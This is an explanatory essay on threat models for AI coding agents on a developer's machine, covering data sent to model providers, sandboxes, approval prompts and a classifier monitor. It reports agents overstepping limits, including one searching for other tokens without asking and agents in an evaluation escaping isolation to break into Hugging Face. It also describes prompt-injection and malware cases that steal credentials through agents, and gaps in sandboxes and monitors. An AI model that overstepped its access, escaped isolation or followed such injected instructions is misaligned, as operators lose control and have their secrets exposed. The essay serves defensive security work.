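# Threat models for AI agents that share a machine with their operator

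## The actors, the data paths and how to list them

A threat model is a written account of what someone wants to protect, who could get at it, and by what routes. Security engineers draw one up before they choose defences, because blocking one route can leave others open. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. These tools do ordinary things such as reading a file, running a shell command, fetching a web page or sending an email. They often run on somebody's own computer while the model runs on a company's servers, so any result the model uses has to be sent from that computer to those servers.

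### Two agents on one laptop

For example, an operator might write software on their own laptop. The disk holds source code, a few SSH keys (files that log the operator in to other machines), a browser profile with live login cookies, years of private messages, and a file named `.env` with the passwords and API keys that the code needs. All of these are secrets, meaning that their disclosure would give someone access or do harm.

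The operator runs two agents. The first, the host assistant, is a tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, which the operator starts like any other program on the laptop's main operating system (the host). The second runs in a Docker container, a group of processes with a restricted view of files and network. This agent reads web pages, answers chat messages and can access one project folder. When something goes wrong in the container, the operator asks the host assistant to read the container's logs and fix the problem.

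Each agent's model runs on the servers of a company, the model provider, rather than on the laptop. The agent's client is the local program that runs the tools and sends requests to the provider. If the host assistant's client sends requests to company A and the containerised agent's client sends them to company B, a stranger's chat message can end up at both companies. B receives it when the containerised agent answers it, and A receives it when the host assistant reads the log.

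### What leaves the machine in one turn

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's client in enough detail to trace how a single file leaves the laptop. In its example, the operator asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to the project's README file.

1. The client assembles a request: standing instructions, a description of each tool, the current folder, the name of the operator's shell, and the operator's message.
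2. The client posts the request to the provider's server.
3. The model outputs a tool call, here the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file.
4. The client runs the command on the laptop and captures whatever it prints.
5. The client appends that text, the tool output, to everything it sent before, and sends the whole lot to the provider.

The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message for the operator instead of another tool call. The provider's servers receive the file's contents in step 5, without direct access to the laptop's disk. The loop would run the same way if the file were `.env` instead of the README.

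A command sends only its output, though, not the files it reads. A command that counts the lines of `.env` sends a number. A test script that loads a key from `.env` sends nothing secret unless its output includes the key, as error messages sometimes do.

The client also sends the same text more than once. Codex keeps its requests stateless, so the client resends the history with each one, including in later turns of the same conversation. If the client reads a file after the third of forty requests, it sends the contents in all thirty-seven remaining requests unless it compacts the history first. Compaction replaces the history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item preserving the model's understanding of the original. This saves space but does not retract text the client has already sent.

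A good deal of data also leaves the machine before the first tool call. Pirch and colleagues study agents like OpenClaw, an open and extensible program that operators run on their own machines. Such an agent begins a turn by loading chat history, preferences, long-term memory and descriptions of its tools. The chat channel and a verbosity setting determine how much of the later traffic the operator sees, so a secret can reach the provider in an intermediate message that never appears on the operator's screen.

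The same loop also brings in text, such as a web page or an email, which comes back as tool output and joins the operator's own words in one sequence. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably tell which instructions came from whom. This makes prompt injection possible. Willison coined the term for text that an agent reads and follows as an instruction although the operator never meant it as one.

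### Permissions, containers and virtual machines

On an ordinary laptop, the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks each file access against the user account that started the program. A host assistant that the operator starts can therefore open nearly everything the operator can, including SSH keys and cookies, unless some further restriction applies.

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, a paper about a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, sorts such restrictions by where the boundary lies.

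- With a shared kernel, the host's own kernel enforces the limits. Containers belong here, as do lighter tools such as bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. A bug in the kernel can undo the restriction.
- With a language runtime, the code runs inside a managed environment such as WebAssembly or the Java virtual machine, and the boundary is part of that environment.
- With a separate kernel, the code runs in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that a hypervisor keeps apart from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. Hostile code has to break out of the VM before it can touch the host.

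Prasakis rates containers below microVMs but declines to rank Seatbelt against either, because that ranking depends on the threat model. The labels can also mislead, since Docker containers on a Mac run inside a Linux VM supplied by Docker Desktop or a similar program, so they share the VM's kernel, not the Mac's.

Which programs run inside the boundary matters just as much. Anthropic documents that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands. The client's own file tools still run directly on the host, as do MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Codex's sandbox covers the shell tool that comes with Codex but not MCP tools, which Bolin says must enforce their own limits. Running the whole client in a container or VM confines all of these. None of the arrangements changes step 5 of the turn, though. Anthropic states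 that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

Most users may not isolate their agents anyway. Of 68 users of coding agents whom Prasakis surveyed, 26 (38.2%) currently ran their agent in an isolated environment and 35 had never done so. This was an informal poll of Prasakis's own contacts and university forums, and a third of the respondents were security people. Prasakis suspects that the true share is well below 38%. One deterrent is the start-up delay, since an agent may launch dozens of commands a minute. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for a rootless Docker container, 100 for the Firecracker microVM and 6 for its own shared-kernel sandbox.

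### The side facing the host and the side facing the network

Prasakis gives every sandbox two boundaries. The south boundary, between the sandbox and the host, protects the host's running system and every file outside the folders that the operator has mounted, or made visible inside the sandbox. The north boundary, between the sandbox and all other machines, keeps the mounted data from leaving and protects outsiders from the agent.

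A fair amount crosses both, even in a system whose author had them in mind. SideKernel mounts the current folder automatically and writably, so the agent can read, alter or destroy anything in it. The clipboard crosses the south boundary as well, and a port that a program opens inside the sandbox becomes reachable from the host. Credentials get stricter treatment. A small proxy on the host adds the operator's Claude login to each request after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent normally has no login to leak. (A first login made inside the sandbox is the exception; SideKernel then moves the credentials out and deletes them.)

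On the north side, SideKernel has a switch that blocks all outbound traffic except to `api.anthropic.com`, which must stay reachable for the model to answer. Step 5 uses this route, so a mounted `.env` can still go to the model provider during ordinary work, even with the switch on.

An egress allowlist gives finer control by limiting which network destinations a restricted process may contact. Wang and Zheng caution that a list of addresses and ports is too coarse by itself, because an attacker's endpoint can share an address with a legitimate one. They prefer rules on the host name, method and path of each web request. For encrypted traffic, such rules require the sandboxed programs to accept a proxy that inspects their requests.

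The host assistant on the example laptop has no south boundary because it already runs on the host. It can read whatever the containerised agent writes to a log or a mounted folder.

### Making the lists

In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) list the assets, sources of hostile input and trusted components for their own agent runtime. An operator can start from the same lists but also has to include honest parties, because a key is disclosed even when a company receives it in the ordinary course of business.

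The list starts with the secrets and every place each one is stored. Jin and colleagues name local files, credentials and environment variables, stored memory and session state, and audit logs. Session state and logs are easy to forget because they hold copies. If an agent prints a key from `.env`, the key is then also in the transcript, the stored record of prompts, tool calls and tool output. Anthropic's *Data policies* describes such copies on the operator's machine and on Anthropic's servers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of hardware-protected computing for agents, adds caches and document stores, and warns that these grow indefinitely with no explicit limit on what belongs in them.

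Next come the actors, meaning every person, company or program that might see the data or influence where it goes:

- the two agents' client programs, and the companies that write and update them;
- other programs under the operator's account, such as package installers, editor plugins and browser extensions;
- suppliers of tools, including MCP servers and "skills" (downloadable instructions, sometimes with code attached);
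- each model provider, and the subcontractors that host its servers or run models for it;
- anyone whose words an agent reads, from the author of a web page to the sender of an email.

The next step is to list each data path separately, because a single entry for "model traffic" would cover only the requests to the model. Commands and tools make their own network requests, and mounts, logs, the clipboard and forwarded ports connect the container to the host. Clients also have paths separate from the conversation itself. Claude Code has a tracing feature, off by default, which according to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* exports records linking each prompt to the tool runs it triggered. The operator chooses where those records go. Anthropic separately collects operational telemetry. Even when an operator has switched Claude Code to another company's servers, the client by default contacts Anthropic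 to check the safety of web domains before fetching from them.

Once the lists are complete, the analyst asks three questions about each pairing of a secret and an actor. Can the actor read the secret? Can the actor cause a program to send it? Does the actor keep a copy?

These questions often have different answers. Suppose the secret is the API key in `.env`, and the host assistant has just printed the file. Company A can read the key, and it keeps a copy for a period that depends on the account. A company may also train models on the data it keeps. Anthropic's *Data usage* says that Anthropic trains new models on data from consumer accounts whose holders have the training setting on, and applies other terms to commercial customers. The author of a hostile web page cannot read anything on the laptop but may get an agent to send the key. A malicious package running under the operator's account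 can open `.env` without an agent. Company B can get the key only if the folder that the operator mounted for the containerised agent contains `.env`, as project folders often do.

The last step is to write, next to every "yes", the control that closes the path and what enforces it. The operator can mount a folder that has no `.env` in it, keep credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox, or restrict the network. A contract can limit data retention, but only the provider can enforce that limit. A sentence in the agent's instruction file, such as "never reveal keys", is not such a control. Pirch and colleagues point out that such an instruction acts only through the model and that later text can override it. Jin and colleagues also do not count natural-language instructions as a security boundary.

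Some data paths on the list will stay open. If the agent must read a file to do its task, the provider gets what the agent reads. The operator can either accept that or give the task to something else.

### Four causes of exposure

An open path becomes an actual disclosure for one of four reasons, and they call for different remedies.

The operator may make a mistake, such as mounting the whole home folder when the agent needs only a project folder. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and others, makes accounting for human failure a separate design principle, citing users who misread permission prompts, administrators who write policies that allow too much, and developers who leave bugs in the code that checks requests.

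The model may go wrong without any outsider's help. It might print an entire configuration file to look up one value, or invent a package name that happens to match a stranger's malware. A model that pursues an aim nobody gave it belongs in the same category, because the operator relies on the same boundary to stop it.

An outside attacker may be at work, through prompt injection, a poisoned tool, malware on the host, or a break-in at the provider.

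A file can also reach the company that runs the model when the product works as its documentation describes. Normal operation is the easiest cause to leave out, because it sets off no alarm and there is no bug to fix.

Real incidents mix these. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case where hidden text in a code file led Claude Code to read keys from a `.env` file and send them out through the address lookups that the network tool `ping` performs. An attacker supplied the text, but the vendor's own rules had a gap. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running `ping`.

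The position paper holds that a policy should block a forbidden action whatever its cause. That seems right when blocking the action, but the cause matters afterwards because the fix depends on it. A stolen key needs replacing at once, and an over-broad mount needs narrowing. A key that reached a provider in normal use may also need replacing, but the new key will leak the same way unless the operator changes what the agent reads.

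### The lethal trifecta and its scope

The best-known rule of thumb about outside attackers is Willison's "lethal trifecta", three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker hides an instruction in the untrusted content, and an agent that follows it collects the private data and sends it out. Almost any outbound channel is enough, including a request to load an image or a link that the user clicks. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security. He advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities together.

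That advice is hard to follow with a single agent. Wang and Zheng observe that a legitimate step often needs all three capabilities, in which case a sandbox around the whole agent cannot separate them. They instead split the task into stages so that no stage both reads untrusted content and has network access. They caution that a hijacked stage can still shape the data it passes on, and that the designer has to get the split right.

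Two agents on one laptop can also complete the trifecta together. The containerised agent reads strangers' messages. The host assistant has the private files and a network connection, and it reads the container's logs. An operator who checks each agent separately might find only two of the three parts in the containerised agent, and only two in the host assistant if they assume it reads only the operator's own files.

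The larger omission here is disclosure to the provider. Willison wrote about theft, and the rule works against it. But even if the agent reads only files that the operator wrote, step 5 still sends those files to the provider. Breaking up the trifecta therefore deals with only one of the four causes of exposure.

### How hostile an agent to assume

Recent papers disagree about whom to treat as the adversary, and the choice determines which components a design may rely on.

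*Twin Agent* (2026) uses one of the milder threat models, in which the attacker acts only through text. It divides what the model reads into a trusted region $T$ (system prompts, the task, verified facts about the environment), an untrusted region $U$ (web content, documents, tool output, bug reports from users) and the interaction history $I_t$. An undefended agent picks its action as $A_t = \pi(T, U, I_t)$. Since $U$ is an input to $\pi$, whoever writes part of $U$ has some influence over the action.

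Jin and colleagues add tool providers to the list of actors, and these may be benign, compromised, misconfigured or malicious. They describe the language model as unreliable rather than malicious, because it can be misled by an instruction, misread a policy or pick an unsafe action. They trust the host application, the runtime that enforces permissions and the operating system. *Sandlock* treats any code that an attacker may have influenced as untrusted, such as package scripts, downloads and model-generated commands. Wang and Zheng trust the kernel, their own supervisor process and the agent's runtime, and leave kernel bugs out of scope.

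*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour, including whether it has hidden aims or planted backdoors, and treats the model as a possible attacker of the enforcement machinery itself. Prasakis makes about the strongest assumption possible, that the agent is an adversary with full privileges inside the sandbox, regardless of why it turned hostile.

Both works cite the incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during an internal evaluation with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents were working on a security test, so the case is little evidence of how often an assistant doing everyday work would try anything similar. But it does show that operators can no longer dismiss a path just because the model would have to attack the sandbox to use it. Prasakis's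 assumption is therefore the sensible default for the south boundary. It requires little of the operator beyond stronger isolation, and it also covers the milder cases.

It does not help with parties that never enter the sandbox. Of these works, only *When Agents Handle Secrets* names privileged infrastructure adversaries, which are people or programs that control the machines an agent's software runs on. On the example laptop, the providers' subcontractors fit that description. Client software is a harder case. Jin and colleagues, like Wang and Zheng, treat the agent's runtime as trusted, which is reasonable for people who build or embed one. An operator who downloads a client from a company and lets it update itself has no such grounds for trust, and should add the client to the list of actors and ask the same three questions about it.

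## Claude Code on the host: an assistant with the operator's permissions

Claude Code, the host assistant on the example laptop, normally runs in the operator's terminal under the operator's user account, so the inventory starts with everything that account can open.

### What the operator's account can read

On a developer's machine that usually includes:

- SSH keys in `~/.ssh`, and cloud credentials in files such as `~/.aws/credentials`;
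- `.env` files, in the current project and in every other project on the disk;
- environment variables, which a program inherits from the shell that started it and which often hold API tokens;
- the browser's profile folder, with its history and cookies;
- shell history and the transcripts of earlier agent sessions.

An agent may search for credentials even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

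The operating system restricts access to part of the list. On a Mac, a program generally needs the operator's consent to read a password that another program stored in the Keychain, the system's credential store. Prasakis's sandbox, SideKernel, cannot fetch an existing Claude login until the operator types a password and approves. Chrome encrypts its cookies with a key kept in the Keychain. macOS also requires the operator's consent before a program opens the Documents or Desktop folder, and it blocks programs without the Full Disk Access permission from reading Safari's data and the Messages archive.

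macOS attaches folder permissions to the terminal application, so an agent inherits any access the operator has given the terminal. macOS does not prompt before a program reads `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` or a project folder outside the protected locations. Linux desktops usually offer less protection, because once the login has unlocked the keyring, most programs under the account can retrieve stored passwords from it. An operator can rely on operating system protections for some browser data and stored passwords, but not for key files.

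### What the built-in sandbox restricts

Claude Code's own sandbox is off until the operator turns it on, with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It then limits the shell commands that Claude runs and every process those commands start. Seatbelt enforces the limits on macOS and bubblewrap does so on Linux. On native Windows there is no sandbox. As of October 2026, Anthropic documents these defaults:

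- **Reading:** commands can read the entire computer, except for certain denied directories. There is no built-in list of credential files to deny, so SSH keys and cloud credentials stay readable until the operator names them.
- **Writing:** commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the operator has added. Even there, they cannot change the files from which Claude Code loads settings and code, or shell startup files and git hooks in the working folder.
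- **Network:** the list of allowed domains starts empty. Commands reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox, and by default the operator gets a prompt when a command needs a new domain. Tools that cannot use the proxy, such as `ping`, cannot connect at all, which should close the route that the `.env` theft described earlier relied on.

Because the read rule is permissive, the sandbox relies mostly on the network rule to prevent data theft. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, said that a compromised Claude Code could no longer steal the operator's SSH keys. With the default settings, a command can still read those keys, and only the network rule stops it from sending them to an attacker. If a command prints the keys, they also go to the model provider as tool output.

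The network limit also has gaps. The proxy allows or blocks connections based on the host name that the command supplies and does not inspect encrypted traffic, so Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may be able to disguise its real destination. Allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` also lets that code send data to anyone's account there. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy allows unlisted domains unless the operator has set a strict allowlist.

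The client's own tools for files and web pages run outside the sandbox, and the client checks its permission rules before running them. A sandbox rule that forbids reading a file does not stop the Read tool, as the University of Vermont's user guidance also explains. A permission rule that denies Read also applies inside the sandbox, because Claude Code copies it into the sandbox's configuration. Neither kind of rule restricts hooks, commands that the client runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the operator's full access.

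Shell commands can also leave the sandbox. If one fails inside it, Claude may retry it outside. In manual mode, the operator sees a prompt before the retry, unless an existing rule, such as one allowing every `curl` command, already approves it. The strict sandbox mode setting turns off these retries. If a required package is missing, the client runs commands without a sandbox unless the operator has configured it to exit.

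Docker commands do not work inside the sandbox. On the example laptop, an operator who wants the host assistant to manage the container therefore has to exempt them, and an exempted command runs with the operator's full access. Allowing sandboxed commands to use Docker's control socket is no safer, since Anthropic says this effectively grants access to the host.

An operator who keeps the built-in sandbox can tighten it considerably. One setting stops sandboxed commands from reading files in the home folder that are outside the working folders. Others block access to named credential files or remove named environment variables before a command starts. The operator can also mask a token held in an environment variable, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to approved hosts. Masking protects the token from both theft and disclosure to the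 provider, because the command never receives the real value and so cannot print it.

### Moving the whole client inside a boundary

Alternatively, the operator can run the entire Claude Code process, including its hooks, inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The sandbox runtime is a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to a whole program. In a container or VM, no tool can reach a project that the operator has not mounted. Anthropic made a related choice for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. Cowork runs code in a VM because its users cannot be expected to judge shell commands.

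A session under the sandbox runtime can still affect the host, because Claude Code needs write access to its configuration folder in the operator's home folder. The session could leave behind a hook or an MCP server there that runs without any sandbox the next time the operator starts Claude Code normally. Anthropic therefore advises operators to deny writes to the files that hold such configuration and to review the writable folders after an unattended run.

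It also says that anyone who turns off permission prompts completely should always work inside a container, a VM or the runtime. The sandbox for shell commands is not enough for unattended work, even when an automatic reviewer replaces the prompts.

It is hard to say how many people follow such advice, but Prasakis's informal survey gives some idea of why most do not. Of the 68 agent users surveyed, 59 ran Claude Code. Among the 35 who had never tried a sandbox, 21 had never considered one and 9 thought the benefit not worth the effort. The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, setting up the environment again from scratch, and sharing files with the host.

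Prasakis calls these results anecdotal signals. Still, the answer "never considered it" from such a technical group suggests that even people who know how to isolate an agent do not yet do it routinely.

### Approval prompts and the classifier that replaces them

Without a boundary, an operator depends on someone judging each action. For a long time the operator did this, responding to a prompt before Claude Code changed a file, ran most commands or used the network. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. The company describes approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. The approval rate doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve.

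According to the same article, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, a figure that dates from October 2025. It measures how much less often Claude Code interrupted people and does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped.

Anthropic's other remedy is auto mode, in which a classifier (here a second model) approves or blocks proposed actions in the operator's place. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks about 0.4% of benign commands, measured on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, meaning those that go beyond what the user authorised. The 17% comes from only 52 real overeager actions, of which the classifier missed nine, so a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, the classifier missed 5.7%.

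The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool output so that hostile text in a file cannot influence the decision, and removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not agreed to overwrite the shared history.

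File reads never reach the classifier, which is the more important limit for someone tracing secrets. Auto mode allows them because they are on a fixed list of tools that cannot modify anything, a sensible exemption if the concern is damage. But when the agent opens `.env` with the Read tool, the key goes to the provider before a person or the classifier has judged the action.

Newer figures make human review look worse. By August 2026 users were approving 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and replaced the command in one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous one. Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about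 5% after fifty or more prompts, and this drop is much better evidence of fatigue than an approval rate.

This was a vendor's study of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose by clicking through. Some real operators will be more careful. Anthropic's earlier article said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. But the August study suggests that few people do, and a difference in motivation does not easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

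An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection at Anthropic's request. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode or any other extra safeguard, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance rather than the classifier's protection.

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, but some operators still work without its review. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, and that nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approve shell commands in advance. Most of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything. Auto mode sets such rules aside, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

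### Credentials sent out at the operator's own request

In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee an email that looked like a colleague's request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary set-up steps, along with instructions to read the employee's AWS credentials and send them to an outside server. The employee ran it. Anthropic found that Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt.

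Anthropic's model-level defences compare an action with what the user wants, and here the user's own message contained the instruction. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. All 25 runs used a single prompt, so they measure how reliably that prompt worked, not how often such emails succeed.

Anthropic names two controls that would have stopped the theft. A network limit would have blocked the upload, whatever the reason for it, and a file boundary would have kept the agent out of the AWS folder. The file boundary protects against more, because a network limit alone keeps the credentials from the thief but still lets them go to the provider if Claude opens the file with its Read tool.

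The built-in sandbox's default settings would not have reliably stopped this attack. Commands can read the AWS credentials, and the upload to a new domain would have triggered an approval prompt for the same person who had pasted the instruction in good faith. To stop this attack, the operator needs a strict allowlist that blocks unknown domains without prompting, or rules that deny access to the credentials, preferably both. The web-fetching tool needs its own permission rules because the allowlist doesn't cover it.

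By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that auto mode should never approve, such as sending secrets to outside parties. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This change might well catch the February prompt, but Anthropic does not report testing it, and a classifier will still miss some cases.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, where somebody pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Staff then added a distinctive marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the text. The host assistant on the example laptop runs the same risk whenever it reads a log where somebody has recorded an attack.

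### Settings that took effect before the operator agreed

When Claude Code starts in a new folder, it asks whether the operator trusts the files there. The folder may contain a settings file that defines hooks, MCP servers and environment variables, so that a team can share one configuration. Anyone who can add files to the project can write those settings, some of which cause programs to run.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws that their company, Check Point, reported to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

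- A hook in the project's settings ran as soon as the researchers accepted the trust prompt. They had expected a separate request for approval, as Claude Code showed for ordinary shell commands.
- A project could approve its own MCP servers in advance. Claude Code then started them while the trust prompt was still waiting for an answer.
- A project could change the address to which the client sent its model requests. Some requests, with the operator's API key attached, went out before the operator had answered.

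Anthropic had fixed all three flaws by the end of December 2025. Claude Code now starts project MCP servers and sends model requests only after the operator has agreed. Anthropic fixed the hook flaw by making the warning clearer.

Anthropic and the researchers disagree about when the hook ran. Anthropic writes that a hook in a project's settings ran before the trust prompt appeared, whereas Donenfeld and Vanunu saw it run after they had clicked "yes". The security advisory for their report, GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), supports the researchers' version and attributes the fault to the warning, which "did not properly document" that acceptance allowed files in the folder to execute without further confirmation. Anthropic may have been describing a different report. The order matters because running code before the user answers is a bug whatever the prompt says, but running it afterwards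 is a bug only if the prompt was unclear.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a similar flaw, in which Claude Code could run code from a project's configuration when it checked the installed version of the package manager Yarn, before the operator had agreed to trust the project. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) records another, in which the client took its permission mode from the project's settings before it determined whether to show the trust prompt. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like a request from the internet.

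The built-in sandbox would not have contained the hook or the MCP servers, since both run outside it. If the operator had started the client in a container or VM, those programs could have reached only what was mounted there. An egress allowlist around the whole client would have blocked the requests that carried the API key to an attacker's server.

### What an operator agrees to by trusting a folder

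Even if every setting waits for the operator's answer, vendors and researchers disagree about what a "yes" covers.

In July 2026 the security company Wiz published a weakness it had found in six coding assistants, including Claude Code. According to The Hacker News, a project could contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. The assistant asked permission to edit what looked like a harmless settings file, and the edit changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the disk. In Wiz's test of Claude Code, the model had already identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval box named only the settings file.

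Wiz argues that people cannot consent to an edit if the approval box names the wrong file. Anthropic replied that the scenario was outside its threat model, because the developer had chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It also said it had added a warning about symbolic links as routine hardening in early February, before Wiz's private report. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem in their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged it but not fixed it at the time of publication.

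The company Forever Security got the same response when it reported a different problem. It examined the browsers built into five coding tools and found that in Claude Desktop (Anthropic's desktop application, not the Claude Code command line), VS Code and Codex, a web page stored in a project could read files from the rest of the disk. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports and pointed to the prompt that asks whether to trust the project. Forever's Gal Weizman answered that the prompt doesn't protect users, because a coding assistant is unusable on an untrusted project and so everyone accepts. Anthropic did accept a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. If both reports described the same flaw, Anthropic's position is less firm than its refusal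 suggests.

The vendors' point about code is reasonable, because a developer who trusts a project will normally install its packages and run its tests, and those programs can already read whatever the operator's account can read. No assistant can make a hostile project safe under those conditions.

But that argument covers only what operators know they are doing. People who open a local page in a browser do not expect it to read their SSH keys, and an ordinary browser would not let it. Similarly, someone who approves an edit to one file has not approved an edit to another. Anthropic accepted much the same reasoning in August 2025, when it reworded its trust warning because users might not have understood what they were allowing. Wiz and Forever have the better case on whether the operator was properly informed, although the newer symbolic-link warning weakens their case for current versions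 of Claude Code.

The dispute matters less for a threat model than for deciding who has to fix the software. Someone who clicks "trust" may well have taken responsibility for the result, but the click does not close any data path, and most people will click it. An operator who wants to look at an unfamiliar project is better off opening it in a container or VM that holds no secrets, where wrongly clicking "trust" does much less harm.

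## The Nx malware of August 2025: other software on the same host

Packages that a developer installs for a project also run under the developer's account, and in August 2025 some of them searched for AI assistants. These packages belonged to Nx, a tool for building large software projects. Developers install Nx about six million times a week from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code.

### Four hours on npm

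Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own post-mortem, traces the attack to an automated check on proposed code changes. The check ran with the project's permissions even when a stranger had written the proposal, and an attacker used it to obtain the token with which Nx published to npm. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* supplies most of the sequence:

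- 21 August: the flawed check went live. A security researcher pointed out the flaw that evening, and the Nx team tried to undo the change the next day, but the old version stayed reachable.
- 24 August: the attacker extracted the publishing token.
- 26 August: the attacker began publishing malicious versions, eventually of eight packages. The first public warning came about two hours later, and npm removed the packages a little over two hours after that.
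- 28 August: attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public.

Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, puts the start at about 22:32 UTC and the exposure at just over five hours, against the Nx team's four.

Each malicious package ran a script when a developer installed it. The script collected environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens. It then checked for three AI assistants (Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon Q). If it found any, it started them with permission prompts turned off and asked them to search the disk and record the paths of files that looked worth stealing. Finally, it created a public repository in the developer's GitHub account and uploaded the results there. Kurmi called the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and theft.

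According to Safety, the Nx team discovered that its extension for the VS Code editor had been fetching the malicious versions automatically, so some victims had not installed anything by hand.

### What the assistants added to the theft

GitGuardian (2025), which looks for leaked credentials, found 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of the public repositories. About half of the secrets still worked when it checked. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets made public, and that others may have run the malware without anything reaching GitHub. In the second phase, Wiz counted over 6,700 private repositories made public, while GitGuardian counted 10,767.

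The assistants contributed little to these totals. GitGuardian found that of 366 systems where the malware called an assistant, only 95 (26%) produced the requested list. Wiz likewise found that the assistants led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Its sample of over 20,000 such files contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets. In many runs the assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

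GitGuardian probably overstates the role of refusals when it suggests that many assistants refused and that such refusals may be a valuable, unplanned security control. Wiz found that Claude rejected almost a quarter of the requests and Gemini a smaller share. If those rates held in GitGuardian's sample, refusals would explain at most about a third of the failures. Other runs failed because the account had no credit, the login did not work, or the operator had never accepted the mode that skips permission prompts. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because of its default restriction to its working folder, which was designed to limit file access.

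These figures describe the models of August 2025. A newer model might refuse more often, but one that complied would also search better.

The malware already ran as the operator, so it could access these files without an assistant. It used the assistants to decide where to look. Any file names returned by an assistant's commands also went to its model provider as tool output, which would not have happened with an ordinary script.

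### Any program under the account

The list of actors had only one line for "other programs under the operator's account". After Nx, that entry needs more detail, because such a program can start the assistant with its own request, use the stored login at the operator's expense, and read the files the assistant keeps.

Malware that starts the assistant itself gets around several defences. Its request arrives as the user's message, like the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted, so there are no hidden instructions for a filter to detect. Reading every permission prompt doesn't protect the operator either, because the malware chooses the session's permission mode and can turn the prompts off.

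An attacker can also use a stolen login elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a laboratory test in which the security company Darktrace used credentials from a developer's machine to direct Claude Code remotely. Once the agent was running, its instructions and results all travelled through Anthropic's normal API address. Darktrace had not seen anyone do this in a real attack.

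### What assistants leave on disk

Kramer (2026), in *Blacklight*, catalogued the files that Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity CLI keep in the operator's home folder. Together with Anthropic's documentation, the catalogue gives an operator a fairly complete list to start from:

- login files, which may hold an access token and a refresh token that can extend access after the first one expires;
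- settings, which can contain API keys and also record which folders the operator trusts, which commands run without approval and which MCP servers the agent can reach;
- transcripts and prompt history, with commands, their output, internal addresses and any credentials that came up;
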